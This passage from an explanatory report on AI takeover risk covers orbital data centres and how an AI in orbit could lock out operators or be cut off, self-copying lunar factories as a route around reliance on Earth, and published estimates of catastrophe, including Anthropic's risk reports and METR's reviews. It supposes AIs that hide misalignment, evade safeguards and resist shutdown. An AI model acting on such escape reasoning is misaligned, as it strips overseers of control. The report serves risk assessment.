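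SpaceX has a much bigger plan, called Starmind. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, conditionally approved up to a million for the project. SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full million by 2040, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute* (2026). Each will measure 70 to 75 metres (Szondy, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, 2026). Nvidia has designed a computing system for them, described in Wall's *The heart of Starmind* (2026).

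If each satellite used 100 kilowatts, a million of them would use 100 gigawatts, as much as about a hundred large power stations produce. A licence is weak evidence that anyone will build them. If each satellite weighed only a tonne and lasted five years, keeping a million in orbit would take 200,000 tonnes of new satellites a year, or 2,000 flights by a rocket that carried 100 tonnes. The world now launches roughly one rocket a day, and most carry far less.

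Cooling is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. Space has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it. A black panel at 60°C radiates about 700 watts per square metre from each side. It also absorbs some heat from the Sun and the Earth, so a two-sided panel might remove about a kilowatt per square metre overall. A 100-kilowatt satellite would need around 100 square metres of radiators and about 300 square metres of solar panels.

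Repairs are harder. Only three to five commercial spacecraft have shown they can dock with another satellite, so a chip that fails in orbit usually stays broken. An AI that moved into such a network would depend on new satellites from Earth. If launches stopped and the satellites lasted about five years, most of the network would be gone within a decade.

An AI in orbit would be harder to unplug than one on the ground but easier to isolate. Nobody can walk up to a satellite and cut its power, and sunlight can keep it running for as long as its parts last. But it can't hide the way thousands of small server sites can, because governments and companies track about 33,500 objects in orbit. It also needs a link to the ground. According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), SpaceX's proposed satellites would send data by laser to one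 another and to Starlink satellites, which would pass it on to authorised ground stations. An AI that lost contact with those stations could still think, but it couldn't earn money, give orders to robots or copy itself to new computers on Earth.

Whether people could cut those links depends on who was helping the AI. SpaceX could normally order its satellites to shut down or leave orbit, unless the AI had locked it out. If a foreign government wanted the AI's help, it could build ground stations, and other countries would then have to jam the signals or attack. Orbital data centres would be safer if their operators kept a separate shutdown command that the AI couldn't change or block. Engineers would have to include it before launch, since nobody could visit a million satellites to add it later.

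### Factories that copy themselves

An AI could escape its dependence on launches if it could build new machines in space. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could make a complete copy of itself. This seems paradoxical, because the machine's instructions would have to describe everything it must build, including the instructions themselves, and that description would have to contain another description, and so on forever.

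Von Neumann avoided this by using the same instructions in two ways. A constructor follows them to build a new machine, and a copier duplicates them without interpreting them. A controller runs the two in turn and puts the duplicate into the new machine. The instructions only have to describe the constructor, copier and controller, and the new machine can repeat the process. Cells do something similar with their DNA, which they read to make proteins and copy for their descendants. But von Neumann imagined his machine surrounded by ready-made parts, so he showed that self-copying is logically possible without showing how to make the parts from rock.

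NASA looked at that problem in a 1980 summer study, published as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*. One team designed a robotic factory for the Moon that would start from a "seed" weighing about 100 tonnes. Its robots, powered by sunlight, would dig up lunar soil, separate it into useful materials, make parts and assemble them into more equipment. The team thought the seed could copy itself in about a year, which is close to the doubling time that Davidson and Hadshar estimate for robot factories on Earth. The factory would make 90% to 96% of its own mass on site. The rest, including computer chips, precision instruments and ball bearings, would come from Earth.

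That last few per cent would hold back growth. After ten yearly doublings, one seed would have become 1,024 factories weighing about 102,000 tonnes in total. If between 4% and 10% of that came from Earth, rockets would have to land roughly 4,000 to 10,000 tonnes of parts on the Moon. If people limited deliveries to 400 tonnes a year, factories that needed 4% of their mass from Earth could add at most 10,000 tonnes a year in total, no matter how many there were. Growth would no longer be exponential, and if deliveries stopped, it would end once the factories had used up their spare parts.

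Making the missing parts on the Moon would take a much larger industrial base, because the AI would have to replace all the suppliers that chip plants rely on. Lunar soil contains plenty of oxygen, silicon, iron and aluminium, but very little carbon, nitrogen or hydrogen, which industry uses in plastics, lubricants and many chemicals. Asteroids could supply some of these, but this would require more spacecraft and longer journeys. An AI could instead stockpile chips before a conflict, because they are light and launching them costs little relative to their value. The stockpile would last only until the chips wore out.

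Engineers have made only modest progress towards such a factory. RepRap, an open-source 3D printer first released in 2008, can print many of its own plastic parts, but people have to supply the motors and electronics and assemble it. Astronauts have used 3D printers on the International Space Station since 2014. On Mars, a NASA experiment made 122 grams of oxygen from the atmosphere between 2021 and 2023. In 2021, Olivia Borgue and Andreas Hein proposed a self-copying spacecraft intended to reproduce 70% of its mass, with its chips and solar cells brought from Earth. No machine has yet turned lunar soil into a working machine on the Moon.

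Better AI could design and run such factories, and may soon speed up much of the remaining engineering. The reward could also be enormous. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg described how self-copying machines could take Mercury apart in about 32 years and surround the Sun with solar collectors. But their plan starts with machines that can already copy themselves, and getting to that point depends on Earth.

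### When space could matter in a conflict

A rogue AI that is still paying for rented servers would gain little from space. It would have to buy launches from a few companies, which check what they carry and need government permission to fly. A network of hidden computers on Earth would be cheaper and harder to find.

Satellites become important once an AI has drones, missiles or a government's army, because it can use satellites to see and to coordinate its forces. By then, a fight over launch sites could matter more than any weapon in orbit. Both sides would need to replace the satellites they lost, and rockets regularly reach orbit from only a few dozen sites. All of these sites are easy to see and within range of missiles.

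Factories in space would matter last, because building them takes so many rockets, chips and robots that an AI able to do it would already be a great power. An AI that powerful might not need the Moon to win. The main exception is a stalemate in which neither side could defeat the other on Earth. If the AI's lunar industry could then double every year without supplies from Earth, it would eventually outgrow any industry there.

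Potapov expects that the prospect of leaving Earth would make an AI less inclined to fight, but a government that didn't want to rely on this could stop sending parts to the AI's industry in space before it could run without them. This would be much less dangerous than bombing the AI's factories on Earth, but it would work only if other countries with rockets stopped too.

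## How likely forecasters and evaluators think it is

Published estimates of the danger range from well under 1% to near certainty, partly because people are estimating different events. Some estimates are for human extinction, others for any permanent loss of control, and several only for the arrival of very capable AI. Their deadlines also range from a few months to a thousand years.

Some estimates apply only if people build a certain kind of AI. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives MIRI's view that human extinction is the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. Someone who put extinction at 90% in that case, but gave only a 20% chance that anyone would build such a system by 2050, would put extinction by 2050 at 18%. *The Problem* also quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who once suggested a 10% chance that AI would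 wipe out humanity within 20 years. In April 2024, Hinton put "the existential threat" above 50%, without giving a time frame.

### Multiplying the steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives one of the most detailed estimates of the chance that AI seeking power in ways nobody intended will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Such a catastrophe would be a drastic loss of what humanity could achieve. Carlsmith split the path to it into six steps and estimated how likely each was if all the earlier ones had happened.

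| Step | Carlsmith's figure | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a reasonable price, AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look worth using | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
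| This grows until nearly everyone is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

These are personal judgements, and Carlsmith calls them unstable. Changing the probability of any step changes the overall estimate in the same proportion. Raising the fifth step from 40% to 80% would double the estimate to 10.3%, and lowering it to 10% would reduce the estimate to 1.3%. A reader who now thinks the first two steps are practically certain, and kept the other figures, would get 9.9%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, but gave no new figures for the steps.

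Carlsmith also tried low and high figures for every step, and got totals from about 1% to about 40%. If all six steps were equally likely, 46% for each would give a total of 1%, and 86% would give 40%. Neither set of answers seems unreasonable for questions this hard, so the method is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for settling on a number.

Multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps can understate the risk. People are reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so they may put each step too low, and the errors compound. If six steps each deserve 95%, the total should be 74%, but someone who cautiously says 85% each time gets 38%. People may also fail to assume that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate the later ones. If AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, safety work has gone badly, and the later steps should be more likely. Yudkowsky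 calls this kind of error the "multiple stage fallacy". The catastrophe could also happen without all six steps, for example if somebody built the AI out of curiosity. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

As a check, Carlsmith redid the estimate with three steps instead of six (65% × 35% × 20%) and again got about 5%. The check is weak because he chose both sets of figures and was already used to thinking in six steps.

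A chain can also overstate the risk, because one step may hide several others that all have to happen. Carlsmith's fifth step covers getting money and compute, avoiding detection, controlling factories and overcoming any response from people and their own AIs. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which compares its claims with Carlsmith's, also treats disempowerment as a single step. Carlsmith also has broader doubts, because detailed pictures of the future usually turn out to be wrong and most of the people Carlsmith discusses the subject with are already worried about it.

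### Surveys and tournaments

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a late 2023 survey by AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The mean was about 16%, because a minority gave very high figures. The median was also 5% for the same outcome within 100 years.

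A separate group of researchers gave a median of 10% to a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI, compared with 5% for the broader question. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the wording must have affected the answers. The survey is good evidence that many AI researchers take the danger seriously, but the difference between 5% and 10% means little. AI researchers also aren't necessarily experts on armies or supply chains.

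Forecasting tournaments give people more time and some reason to be careful. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts on various risks and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. They spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023) gave the median answers for 2100 in *Forecasting Existential Risks*:

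| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction, leaving fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |

Months of argument barely narrowed the gap. The institute then tried a smaller group, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg et al., 2024). Eleven people worried about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and eleven sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The organisers asked them to find questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But the participants expected the answer to even a very good question to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

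The two sides did not mainly disagree about the next few years. The sceptics expected change to be slow and people to adapt, and wanted strong evidence before predicting something unprecedented. The worried group thought that creating something more capable than people was itself a reason to expect disaster. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery. Many sceptics therefore seem to doubt that the danger will arrive quickly more than they doubt that it exists.

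In 2025 the institute checked the original tournament's short-term forecasts and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. This should reduce confidence in sceptical forecasts that rely on slow progress. But the people with the best short-term records were about as worried about extinction as the others, so the check didn't show whose long-term forecasts to trust.

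The institute has since started a standing panel of experts. In the first results, from November 2025, the experts put the chance of a scenario of very rapid AI progress by 2030 at 23% on average. They were not directly estimating the chance of a takeover. Arguments over AI's economic effects have been just as hard to resolve. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) says that the two groups stayed far apart even with an incentive to find common ground, perhaps because they started from different beliefs about the world.

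### Starting from past cases

Another method is to look at how often similar things have happened. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff compares superhuman AI with new species, inventions, faulty products, governments and companies. The estimated chance of human extinction by 2070 ranges from 0.01% to 17% depending on how these cases are combined, with averages between 0.03% and 4%. The AI's expected share of the resources people now control is much higher, between 5% and 60%, with averages of 16% to 26%.

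The choice of cases largely determines the answer. For inventions, Freitas-Groff uses a standard formula for an event that has never happened. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions, the chance that the next invention causes extinction is 0.5/(*n* + 1). Counting 81 threatening inventions gives 0.6%, while counting only seven gives 6%.

An average resource share of 20% could mean that AI is certain to control a fifth of all resources, or that it has a one in five chance of controlling all of them. Control could also be harmless, since governments control many resources and most people accept that. Still, this is one of the few estimates to separate control of resources from extinction, and it suggests that AI control of resources is far more likely.

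### What evaluators say about existing models

AI companies now assess the risk from models they already run, usually in words instead of percentages. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low for the models the company had in July. According to *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, that rating doesn't cover automated research or chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic assessed separately.

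Anthropic argued that its models probably couldn't do much in secret, that the misalignment it knew about would do little harm, and that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It said that if such misalignment had gone unnoticed, safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. But detection and safeguards are not independent. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model is hiding severe misalignment, and safeguards fail against 30% of ordinary dangerous behaviour. Multiplying gives a 0.6% chance of both, but that is probably too low, because a model that can fool its developer's tests is likely to be better than average at getting past safeguards.

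Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose, based on examples that the company had left out of the public version.

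The reviewers based this fairly brief review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but did neither. The reviewers' reason for agreeing matters more than their agreement, since a model that is safe mainly because it lacks ability gives little reassurance about the next one.

METR had much more access to private data for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the study of four companies mentioned earlier, covered the smaller event of AI agents running without permission inside a company.

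The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives no probability for loss of control. In February, before the summer's break-ins, the report said that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities but were improving at some of them, such as working on their own for long periods. It also noted that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

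Evaluators have no agreed way to turn such evidence into a number. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that a good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on such tests. She thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

### Forecasts of when AI will be capable enough

The AI Futures Project's November forecasts cover AI's capabilities, not whether it will take over. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They used several methods to forecast an earlier milestone, an AI that could replace the best human researchers. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027, and extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does gives late 2027. Staff reports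 of how much AI speeds up their work point to mid-2028. The project's own model gives February 2027 when limited to runs that match METR's estimate of the current speed-up.

The methods give fairly similar results, but they all extrapolate from the same recent burst of progress, much of it at one company. METR would not have been surprised if progress at that company were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If the true figure is near the bottom of that range, the forecasts should be later.

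Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Patel reports that Erdil sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Both think that even 20% is high enough to need a serious plan.

They differ by a factor of about two and a half. The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament differed by a factor of eight on extinction, and the two groups in the later study differed by a factor of more than 150. These were different people answering different questions, but the comparison suggests that people disagree more about what capable AI would do than about when it will arrive. Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagreed about how well future AIs would treat people, and about how reassuring it is that present ones mostly seem nice.

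Paul Christiano's forecast addresses takeover most directly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that Christiano thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months and wants developers to pause. But the one in three chance mentioned earlier was for AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. The chance of an actual overthrow is lower, unless every such AI would certainly try and succeed.

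### What the estimates combine

Few of these estimates give separate chances for an AI gaining resources, building industry and winning a war. Carlsmith combines all three into one step, and the tournament's questions covered only deaths. Carlsmith would probably count an AI ruling a living and fairly prosperous population as a catastrophe, but it would not count as one in the tournament.

This makes it hard to update the estimates when new evidence arrives about robots or drones. Suppose Carlsmith's 40% for the fifth step came from two independent routes: a 30% chance that an AI wins with factories and weapons people hand over, and a 14% chance that it wins with industry it builds itself. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7 × 0.86, or about 40%. If robot factories then turned out to grow too slowly to matter, only the first route would remain, and the overall risk would fall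 from 5.1% to 3.9%. If the two chances were swapped, which would fit Carlsmith's published figures equally well, the risk would fall to 1.8%.

Other researchers have judged individual parts of a takeover scenario. Cotra and Lee give very different dates for self-sufficient AI, and RAND researchers thought extinction would be extremely hard to cause but could not rule it out. Multiplying these judgements would not give the chance of a takeover, because an AI might take over while it still needed people, and might never try to kill everyone. Forecasters would have to estimate each part assuming the earlier ones had happened, with separate estimates for an AI that escapes and one that people put in charge.
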